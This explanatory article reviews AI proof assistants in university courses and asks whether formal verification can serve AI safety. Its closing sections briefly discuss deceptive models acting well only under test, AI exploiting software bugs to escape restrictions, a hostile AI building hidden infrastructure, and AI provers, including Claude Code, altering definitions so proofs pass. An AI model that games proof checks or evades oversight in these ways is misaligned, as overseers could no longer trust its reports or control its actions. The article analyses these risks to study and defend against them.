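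Proof assistants are still rare in mathematics teaching, according to *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026). It cites a first-year course in which some students thought Lean had improved their understanding of rigour, while others struggled with the syntax, the unnatural style of proof and the time it took. AI could remove much of the trouble with syntax. That may make proof assistants more practical for teaching reasoning, but it may also make courses on the proof assistants themselves harder to grade.

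### How four courses use and grade proofs

The table compares two Rocq courses with two Lean courses. The Rocq courses are the one in Ringer's *Software Foundations* syllabus (2026) at the University of Illinois and EPFL's *CS-428* (2026). The first Lean course, the University of Warwick's *MA4N1-15 Theorem Proving with Lean*, is a module for fourth-year mathematics students. The second, the University of Washington's eXperimental Lean Lab, gives undergraduates course credit for formalization projects, as Alper (2025) describes in *Embracing AI and Formalization*.

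| Course | Assessment | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, autumn 2026 | Exercises in pairs 60%, discussions 40% | Allowed, but strongly discouraged early on and later encouraged only where it helps students learn |
| EPFL, spring 2026 | Labs, quizzes and in-person checks 40%, team project 60% | Students may ask AI for ideas or explanations, but may not submit AI-written code or text, or give a model the assignment |
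| Warwick | Group formalization 70%, outline 10%, individual video 20% | The published assessment scheme doesn't mention AI |
| Washington | Group project for some course credit | Alper's account gives none |

Talia Ringer, who teaches the Illinois course, calls its policy "teaching, not policing" and tells students that AI can solve most of the exercises. Students work in pairs through twelve chapters of a standard Rocq textbook, with instructions for each exercise on how they may use AI. For the other 40% of the grade, each student helps lead two class discussions and takes an active part in four more. Handing everything to an agent may be more awkward with a partner, but the two students can also agree to do it. No graded work requires a student to prove a theorem alone, so the course depends heavily on students wanting to learn.

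EPFL relies more on supervision. The take-home labs, which require 6 to 12 hours each, count for only 16% of the final grade. The last assignment, the exam lab, counts for another 16%. Students start it in class, where they have 1 hour and 45 minutes with Rocq and their own earlier solutions but no AI. They can then finish it at home, and the score combines their work at the end of class with the final version. Three closed-book quizzes together count for 4%.

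Another 4% comes from a "checkoff", in which each student presents a lab solution in person for about ten minutes. They spend three of those minutes explaining the plan of one proof as if to a computer scientist who has never seen Rocq, without looking at the code or using Rocq terms such as "tactic" or "destruct". Then they show how the code follows the plan. A student could memorize an agent's explanation, but would probably struggle to answer questions about it.

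The project is harder to protect from AI-written code. Teams of three choose something to formalize and spend eight weeks on it, and EPFL requires a paragraph disclosing their AI use. Submitting AI-written code is still banned, but nobody can tell from the finished proof whether a team complied. The grading partly allows for this. The presentation is worth 24% of the final grade, with a fifth of its points for answering questions, while the proposal, report and code together are worth 18%. The weekly progress updates are worth another 18%.

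Warwick's scheme is more exposed to AI use because 80% of the grade comes from group work done outside class. In the video, each student has up to four minutes to explain their own contribution. This helps the teacher distinguish between group members, but the teacher can't ask follow-up questions because the explanations are recorded.

Grades matter less in Washington's lab, and its lessons are mostly about choosing good projects. Since 2022 it has run more than thirty projects, usually with groups of two to four students over a ten-week quarter. Alper found that students should already know the mathematics well, since learning it and formalizing it at once was too much. Letting beginners design their own projects worked poorly because they couldn't tell what was feasible. Many textbook exercises were awkward to formalize, and examples and counterexamples worked better. In a few groups one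 student may write most of the code, which Alper accepts as long as the others are learning.

Agents have changed what is feasible in ten weeks, so some of this advice may already be out of date. The advice to know the mathematics first probably still holds, because students need that knowledge to check what an agent has formalized. In 2025 the lab became part of a broader Math AI Lab, where students also work on formalization with language models and design their own tactics. Neither Washington nor the other three courses seems to have published evidence on how its approach to AI affects learning.

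### What happened in courses that allowed AI

The oldest evidence is from a spring 2023 formal methods course at Brown University, where Prasad, Greenman and colleagues gave 64 students free access to a language model inside their code editor (*Generating Programs Trivially*, 2023). The students mostly wrote specifications in Forge, a teaching language in which a solver searches for counterexamples. They could submit the model's answers if they credited the model. Over ten weeks they sent 293 prompts, many of them during the introductory lab and 55 unrelated to the course. The researchers spent $1.16 of the $2,500 they had budgeted.

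In a survey afterwards, 25 students said they had avoided the model because it might interfere with their learning, and 12 were afraid that using it would break the rules, although it was allowed. The tool was also poor. It had no access to earlier prompts or the rest of the student's file. When a student asked about `one`, a keyword in Forge, it defined the English word.

Instructors should not expect students to hold back from using AI now. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) reports that the share of students who used LLMs varied by assignment, from 15% in software engineering to 90% in algorithms. Students reported their own use, so the real figures could be higher.

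Klawa and colleagues studied three online courses at Indiana University East in spring 2025, two in abstract algebra and one in topology. The instructor allowed Microsoft Copilot for all assignments but required students to check its answers, use only results the course had covered, and cite each result by its textbook number. Students submitted homework twice, with feedback in between.

Seventeen students answered the survey, two of them for two courses each. In 8 of the 19 responses, students said they hadn't used AI, and in 7 they considered using it cheating, although the policy allowed it. Those who used it mostly looked up concepts or asked for starting points. One student said working with AI proofs in class discussions was "more like debugging code than writing a proof". Students found citing theorem numbers tedious, but it helped at least one of them find mistakes in Copilot's answers.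 The instructor thought homework quality had generally fallen.

The study didn't measure learning, and fewer than a third of the invited students took part. Its most hopeful finding, that some students learned by correcting the AI, also depended on Copilot often being wrong. A current model would get most of these proofs right, so teachers who want students to practise finding errors will increasingly have to add the errors themselves.

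Computing teachers have mostly responded to AI by changing how they assess students. Gordon, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report*, surveyed educators between May and October 2025 and received 763 responses, although only about 500 people answered most of the questions. Of the 459 who answered a question about assessment, 68% had changed theirs because of AI. Among the 276 who described the changes, 56 mentioned more in-person or supervised exams, 38 mentioned giving less weight to take-home work, and 36 mentioned having students explain or defend their work orally. Only 17 mentioned trying to detect AI use.

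People who had already changed their courses may have been more likely to answer the survey, which was about programming in general. One popular change was pen-and-paper assessment, which thirty-five teachers had adopted and one respondent called "complete nonsense" for programming. Pen and paper would be worse for Lean or Rocq, because people write formal proofs by reading the proof state after each tactic, and paper doesn't show it. EPFL's exam lab avoids this problem by keeping the proof assistant and removing only the AI.

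### Tutors that check their advice in Lean

Students still need help while they practise, and a general chatbot may give them the whole answer or a wrong one. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype tutor built by the group at the University of California, Berkeley, that later made LeanSide.

Suppose a student is proving *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for natural numbers by induction on *b*. In the second case, the student may assume *a* + *d* = *d* + *a* and has to prove *a* + (*d* + 1) = (*d* + 1) + *a*. Two rewriting steps turn this into (*a* + *d*) + 1 = (*d* + *a*) + 1. If the student now writes "both sides are equal, so we are done", they have forgotten to use the assumption. LeanTutor handles this in three stages:

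1. A language model translates the proof into Lean one step at a time, and Lean checks each step. The last one becomes `rfl`, which works only if Lean can see that the two sides are the same. Lean rejects it.
2. LeanTutor removes the bad step and has the model suggest 12 possible tactics. Lean tries them, and the search continues until it finds a complete proof. Here the proof begins by rewriting with the assumption.
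3. The model uses Lean's error and the tactic from the second stage to describe the mistake, give a hint, and state the next step.

LeanTutor's weak point was the translation. Patel and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini, a small model, on simple proofs about natural numbers. They wrote the proofs themselves and made some incorrect by deleting a step. Even with a teacher's solution to consult, the model faithfully translated only 18% of the correct proofs from start to finish, and 30% of the incorrect ones up to and including the error. If the translation is wrong, LeanTutor may tell a student that a correct step is a mistake.

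Two graduate students rated the feedback on 21 incorrect proofs that LeanTutor had translated successfully. Its hints scored 3.7 on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with 3.1 for the same model without Lean. Both scored 3.4 for identifying the error, so Lean improved the hints but not the explanations of what had gone wrong. This was a small test on proofs chosen to suit the system, and no students used LeanTutor.

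Students could use LeanSide for 13 weeks of their linear algebra course. It checks each step of a student's proof and, if every step passes, checks whether the steps together prove the theorem.

This design has the same problem as automatic grading. If a student writes only the conclusion, a good prover may fill in the whole argument and mark the step correct. Guo and colleagues therefore matched some of the lemmas in LeanSide's library to items in the teacher's marking scheme. If proving a single step needs more than one of these lemmas, LeanSide warns the student that the step is too big. Some students used the warnings as hints because they showed which reasoning was missing.

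Lean's error messages were less useful for teaching. Experts judged that 61 of 97 messages about individual steps identified the mistake as a human would, but only 3 of 13 messages about unfinished proofs did, compared with 11 of 13 hints based on the marking scheme. After seeing the comments in the Lean code, one student realized that a step had passed trivially because both sides were 0, which is the kind of thing an auditor has to notice.

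Guo and colleagues didn't compare LeanSide with another tutor or test students afterwards without it, so nobody knows whether it helps people learn to prove. Its hints resemble the kind of help that did the least harm in the randomized trials. But a student who wants the full answer can open another chatbot, so a tutor doesn't solve the problem of grading.

### Assignments about the work AI leaves to people

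Carreira and colleagues, who ran the Dafny experiment, recommend designing exercises with AI in mind so that students learn instead of handing the work to the AI. One option is to ask students to find the flaw in a specification. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list of natural numbers, but the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. The instructor could ask students to write an incorrect program that meets this specification. A program that returns the sum of the list would do so, because a sum of natural numbers is never smaller than any of the numbers added.

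The obvious repair is to require that the result also occur in the list. But then no program can meet the specification for an empty list, so students have to add the assumption that the list isn't empty. Students have to think of the wrong program and the repaired specification themselves, but Lean can confirm that the program meets the first specification and fails the repaired one.

Claude found flaws in the CLEVER benchmark, so an agent could also do this exercise, and probably any other exercise short enough for a course. An exercise is more worthwhile if it teaches a skill that people still need, but that doesn't make it safe to grade as homework.

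Repairing a false lemma is another good exercise. EPFL's instructions for project updates include a made-up example in which a team tries to prove that the order of two insertions into a tree makes no difference. The lemma is false because the first element inserted into a simple search tree stays at the top, so inserting 1 and then 2 gives a different tree from inserting 2 and then 1. The team replaces equality with a weaker relation, such as containing the same elements. To judge this repair, students have to work out whether the rest of the proof needs identical trees or only trees with the same contents.

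A teacher could also grade students on the supervision task from the trial proposed earlier, giving them an agent that is stuck on a lemma like this one.

| Assignment | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Start a proof in class without AI and finish it at home | Yes, at EPFL |
| Explain a proof plan aloud without code | Yes, at EPFL |
| Explain why an AI-written answer is wrong, or decide whether to accept AI-written code | Yes, in programming exams that Gordon and colleagues describe |
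| Inspect a specification, explain an intermediate goal, and fill in a missing proof | Proposed by Nagashima |
| Repair a false lemma | EPFL's sample update describes one, but it isn't a set exercise |
| Supervise an agent that is stuck on a false lemma | Apparently not |

Nagashima proposes using the fourth assignment to evaluate ProofStudio, which runs five proof assistants in a web browser and has an AI helper. ProofStudio includes the same ten examples, such as insertion sort, in each proof assistant, so learners could compare how to state what "sorted correctly" means in each one. So far, one doctoral student is using it informally to learn Lean.

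A sensible course could combine EPFL's supervised tests with Illinois's permission to use AI later on. EPFL finds out what students can prove alone, but because it bans AI-written code, they get no official practice directing an agent, which is how many of them will probably work. Illinois gives its students some of that practice but never tests them alone. In a combined course, students would prove small theorems by hand under supervision, then use agents openly for a project and answer questions in person about its definitions and assumptions.

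The main drawback of individual checks is the staff time they take. At ten minutes per student, they take 10 hours for a class of 60 and more than 40 hours for a class of 250. That may be too much for the roughly one in eight courses in the ACM survey that had more than 250 students. The courses at Orsay and Brown had about 60 students each, and a course of that size could probably manage the checks.

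## Do these tools open formal verification to AI safety researchers?

In 2026, AI agents proved a theorem in Lean that two AI safety researchers had failed to prove by hand. Proofs about security-critical software are also getting easier to produce, but still require security specialists. It is much harder to prove that an AI agent's actions won't harm anyone, because somebody first has to describe the relevant part of the world and define harm, and AI provers help little with either task.

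### Why some safety researchers want proofs

AI developers mostly check a model by testing it and by having people try to make it misbehave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that these methods can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT went through months of testing, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well only during it.

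They propose giving AI systems a quantitative guarantee instead. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would have to cover what people could do with a given sequence, and the machine would make a sequence only if there were a proof that the risk stays below a set limit.

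The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm and can cover a range of possible world models. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are hard to define formally.

### How the plans changed

David Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research funding agency ARIA. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, for example in balancing a power grid. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. It set aside £18 million for a team to train AI models for this work.

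ARIA cancelled that team in November 2025, before choosing anyone. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to software tools for writing and checking formal models. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, rewrote its plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the first application.

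Others made similar changes. The newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (short for guaranteed safe AI) became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its author still liked the 2024 proposal but found it very "scifi", and thought "guarantee" was the wrong word for one imperfect layer of defence among several.

Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others launched in 2026, has a different use for proofs. It plans to automate much of its research on AI alignment, and proofs would help its staff tell real progress from apparent progress. It aims to prove that some training methods would be safe under simplifying assumptions, not that neural networks are safe. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs.

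### Three jobs compared

How much AI provers help depends on what a safety researcher wants to prove.

| Task | A theorem from an alignment paper | Software that an AI system runs on | An AI agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing specifications | The theorist | Security engineers, who decide what an attacker can do and what counts as a leak | Possible for narrow tasks, but nobody knows how to do it in general |
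| Choosing definitions | The theorist, often with difficulty | Systems engineers, building on existing models of languages and processors | Experts in every field the agent affects |
| Planning proofs | Mostly AI | Mostly AI, with some human help on invariants | Mostly AI, if a good model exists |
| Finding lemmas | AI | AI | AI, if a good model exists |
| Writing tactics | AI | AI | AI, if a good model exists |
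| Maintaining proofs | AI, and seldom necessary | AI, after each change to the code | Experts have to keep the world model up to date |
| Auditing | A theorist who can read Lean statements | Security specialists, including teams that attack the system | Experts in those fields and the people at risk |

### Proving a theorem about alignment

John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural latents, which are meant to capture concepts that different minds, human or artificial, would share. For example, suppose *X* and *Y* are two long series of tosses of the same biased coin, and *V* is the coin's bias. Someone who knows *V* learns nothing about either series from seeing the other, and either series alone is enough to estimate *V*.

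Real concepts fit these conditions only roughly, so the theory measures the errors. *I*(*A*;*B*|*C*) is the information that *A* gives about *B* to someone who already knows *C*. The three errors for *V* are *I*(*X*;*Y*|*V*), *I*(*V*;*X*|*Y*) and *I*(*V*;*Y*|*X*), which are all 0 for a perfect natural latent.

*V* may involve randomness that isn't in the data. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that some function Γ of *X* and *Y*, such as a rounded estimate of the bias, always does almost as well. If *H*(Γ|*X*) is the remaining uncertainty about Γ for someone who knows *X*, the claim is that some Γ satisfies the following for every *V*:

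*I*(*X*;*Y*|Γ) + *H*(Γ|*X*) + *H*(Γ|*Y*) ≤ *C* · [*I*(*X*;*Y*|*V*) + *I*(*V*;*X*|*Y*) + *I*(*V*;*Y*|*X*)]

The constant *C* has to be the same for all finite *X* and *Y*. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had a similar result with a constant of 9, until Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair.

Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, reports that he then spent about a month trying different ways of using AI models with Lean and got a complete proof for *C* = 1771. He had not studied the proof closely and considered it too ugly to write out in prose. Other people, also using AI, lowered the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7. One of them found by computer calculation, though not in Lean, that *C* must be greater than 2.

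Replies to Lorell's post describe several problems. One person had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's model Fable to prove the same theorem. Fable produced a claimed result but found and fixed flaws dozens of times while formalizing it, and the person gave up. The version that lowered the constant to 698 still had 1771 in the general theorem that other files would use.

The most instructive mistake came from someone who used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of variables. They read the definitions and statements, were satisfied with them, and published the proof. But it covered only weak natural latents, which you can recover after leaving out any one variable. The intended theorem was about strong natural latents, which you can recover from any single variable. The two conditions are identical when there are only two variables, so the difference hadn't mattered before.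 The author noticed the mistake and later proved both versions.

AI also helped to rule out a false conjecture. One participant wanted a cleaner theorem, in which *I*(*X*;*Y*|Γ) could be no larger than *I*(*X*;*Y*|*V*) and only the other errors could grow, by at most a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in which *X* is a fair coin toss, *Y* is an unreliable copy of *X*, and *V* reveals *X* with probability *λ* and otherwise reveals nothing. As *λ* shrinks, the other errors of *V* shrink too, but those of any permitted Γ stay above a fixed amount. The ratio of Γ's other errors to *V*'s is at least 1/*λ*, so no constant factor works.

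A second case came in November. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theory for AI safety, had compared two ways of describing a sequence of *n* symbols. One interleaves shorter sequences, as when `abc` and `123` give `a1b2c3`, and the other copies symbols between evenly spaced positions. She proved that the shortest copying description is at most about *n*^(1/3) times as long as the shortest interleaving one, and asked whether the bound could be improved. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) shows that the right exponent is 1/4. Kosoy also has a bound on how many mistakes an efficient prediction method makes, and the result limits what that bound can guarantee for interleaved sequences.

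Agents running Claude and Codex found the proofs, wrote the Lean code and drafted the paper, with Claude and Codex reviewing each other's work. Mayer chose the questions, asked for better exponents and simpler proofs, and compared the Lean versions of the three main results with the text. Codex audited the full paper four times and found errors three times, which the agents corrected. Mayer caught other errors, including an argument that was missing one half. The paper gives no figure for how long this took.

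Lorell and Mayer knew their subject well, as did the student who formalized a paper on rounding. For theorists like them, AI provers seem to have removed most of the labour of formal proof. They still need to read Lean well enough to notice when a definition is slightly wrong.

But few questions in AI safety are precise enough to hand to a prover. One participant in the natural latents work used a lot of AI time on a problem they didn't think was especially important to the wider research. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician's funding proposal on Manifund, argues that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. The mathematician asked for between $7,000 and $30,000 to write formal statements by hand and have AI prove them, but the page shows no bids. Resolution also thinks choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

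### Securing the software that AI runs on

An AI system runs on ordinary software, such as operating systems and web servers. An attacker who finds a bug in that software might steal the model or other people's conversations, and the AI itself might use the bug to get around its restrictions. Such software is much easier to specify than the world outside it. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that systems with verified components such as the seL4 kernel, including systems on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by security experts.

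AI provers now do most of the proof work, as in Anthropic's no-crash proofs for open-source libraries. It is harder to say what a leak is. For a program with public input *p* and secret *s*, a common specification is:

∀*p*, *s*, *s*′, output(*p*, *s*) = output(*p*, *s*′)

If changing the secret *s* never changes the output, nobody can learn *s* from the output. This is a reasonable requirement when *s* is another user's conversation, but it makes no sense when *s* is the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because the answers are supposed to depend on them. For the weights, somebody has to decide how much the answers may reveal.

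Even a good specification can leave out something an attacker can observe. A program might give the same output for two secrets but take longer for one of them. To rule this out, the specification has to treat running time as part of the output, which requires a model of the processor. The newsletter on AI security calls this kind of problem the "world-spec gap".

Most people who know about such attacks are security engineers. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it. ARIA expects strong teams to combine expertise in security, systems engineering, formal methods and AI-assisted work, and it helps applicants find collaborators. A safety researcher with a background in machine learning would probably need to join such a team, even though an agent could write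 the proofs.

Verified software also solves only part of the safety problem, since a perfectly secure server can still deliver dangerous instructions. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says it isn't a substitute for working on AI safety.

### Proving that an AI agent will do no harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Verification could show that the design had no errors for allowed inputs, but not that the spacecraft would land safely.

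The DNA machine is a much harder case. To predict whether an unfamiliar virus is dangerous, a world model might have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A reply to the essay points out that the problem exists even without biology. For example, an AI agent could accidentally cause damage by sending a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. A specification that forbids such damage would have to describe every system the agent might affect, including flaws that nobody has found. It would be easy to specify that the agent must not affect anything, but then the agent would be useless.

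A little arithmetic shows why better provers don't help much here. Suppose a proof bounds the probability of harm by *δ* if the world model is right, and the model has a probability *μ* of being wrong. Then the best overall bound is roughly:

*P*(harm) ≤ *δ* + *μ*

If *δ* is one in a million but *μ* is 1%, the total is still about 1%. An AI prover can reduce *δ*, but reducing *μ* takes better knowledge of the world. Using a range of world models, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, helps only if one of them is close enough to the truth.

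Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. One reason given is that even simple versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is weaker evidence against guaranteed safe AI, because software often solves particular cases of NP-complete problems, and engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify.

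That is also Steve Omohundro's main reply to Dickson. Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, says that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems to be provably safe. He adds that physicists know the basic laws behind everyday events, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. An untrusted AI could submit a design with a proof, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design.

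The argument about physics is the weakest part of his reply. Knowing the basic laws doesn't make it feasible to calculate what a virus will do to a person, and engineers' models usually rely on measurements and approximations. His argument about design is much better for systems with a limited job. Ammann describes an automatic controller with a monitor and a backup controller, with one proof covering all three. For a power grid, engineers know which quantities matter and what limits they must stay within.

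World models could also improve. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models of their surroundings that people can analyse formally, and update them when observations don't fit. Earlier research has shown how to measure the error in some learned models. Better world models could help in a warehouse or a power station, but they don't define harm for an agent that can send email to anyone.

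Omohundro told a critic that he focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. The critic accepted that this would be useful but objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

In 2024 he also relayed a forecast by several experts that AI would match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. That forecast has held up well, but the problems Dickson described remain. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity fits his view of what is feasible soon, though ARIA attributes the move mainly to the speed of AI progress and the need for quick results.

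### Relying on proofs that AI wrote

Safety researchers have an extra reason to be careful with AI-written proofs, because the AI that writes a proof may be the system whose honesty is in doubt, or a closely related model. That AI could choose a definition that makes a dangerous system look safe, whereas most of the misleading proofs described so far came from honest mistakes or from people testing the tools.

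Optimists say a proof assistant makes it unnecessary to trust a proof's author. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that experts won't be able to keep up with superhuman AI arguments by reading them, and that with Lean they only have to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Dalrymple says in the ARIA interview that a kernel's feedback is harder for an AI to game than a set of tests.

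An independent kernel strengthens this argument, although the false Collatz disproof got past two kernels. An AI looking for ways to cheat is more likely to find such a combination of bugs than a person making ordinary mistakes. But with several well-tested kernels, a false proof is probably a smaller risk than a misleading statement.

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system. In debate, a proposed training method, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. A theorem might show that honest arguments win once neither AI can improve its strategy. Resolution points out that such a theorem would be useless if training never reached that point in practice. It therefore expects to need experiments even when it has a formal proof.

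Asking another AI to check the statement helps catch honest mistakes but is less reassuring about cheating. After somebody had two models examine Lorell's proof, another reader suggested that the models could miss a deception without conspiring, because text written by a cheating AI might lead the AI reading it to cheat too. A better check came from someone who had formalized the conjecture by hand before Lorell published. They adapted Lorell's proof to their own statement and ran Comparator, so nobody had to rely on an AI's version of what the theorem meant.

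gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends Comparator to newcomers too, along with a similar tool called SafeVerify. For larger projects, *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that lists the definitions that can affect what a theorem means and leaves out those that matter only to its proof.

It isn't clear how well people would catch an AI that was trying to fool them. The mathematician behind the Manifund proposal had already seen Claude Code change definitions to make a proof easier, and suggested testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formalizations. The results might be discouraging, since the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study missed about half of the wrong assertions even though nobody had disguised them.
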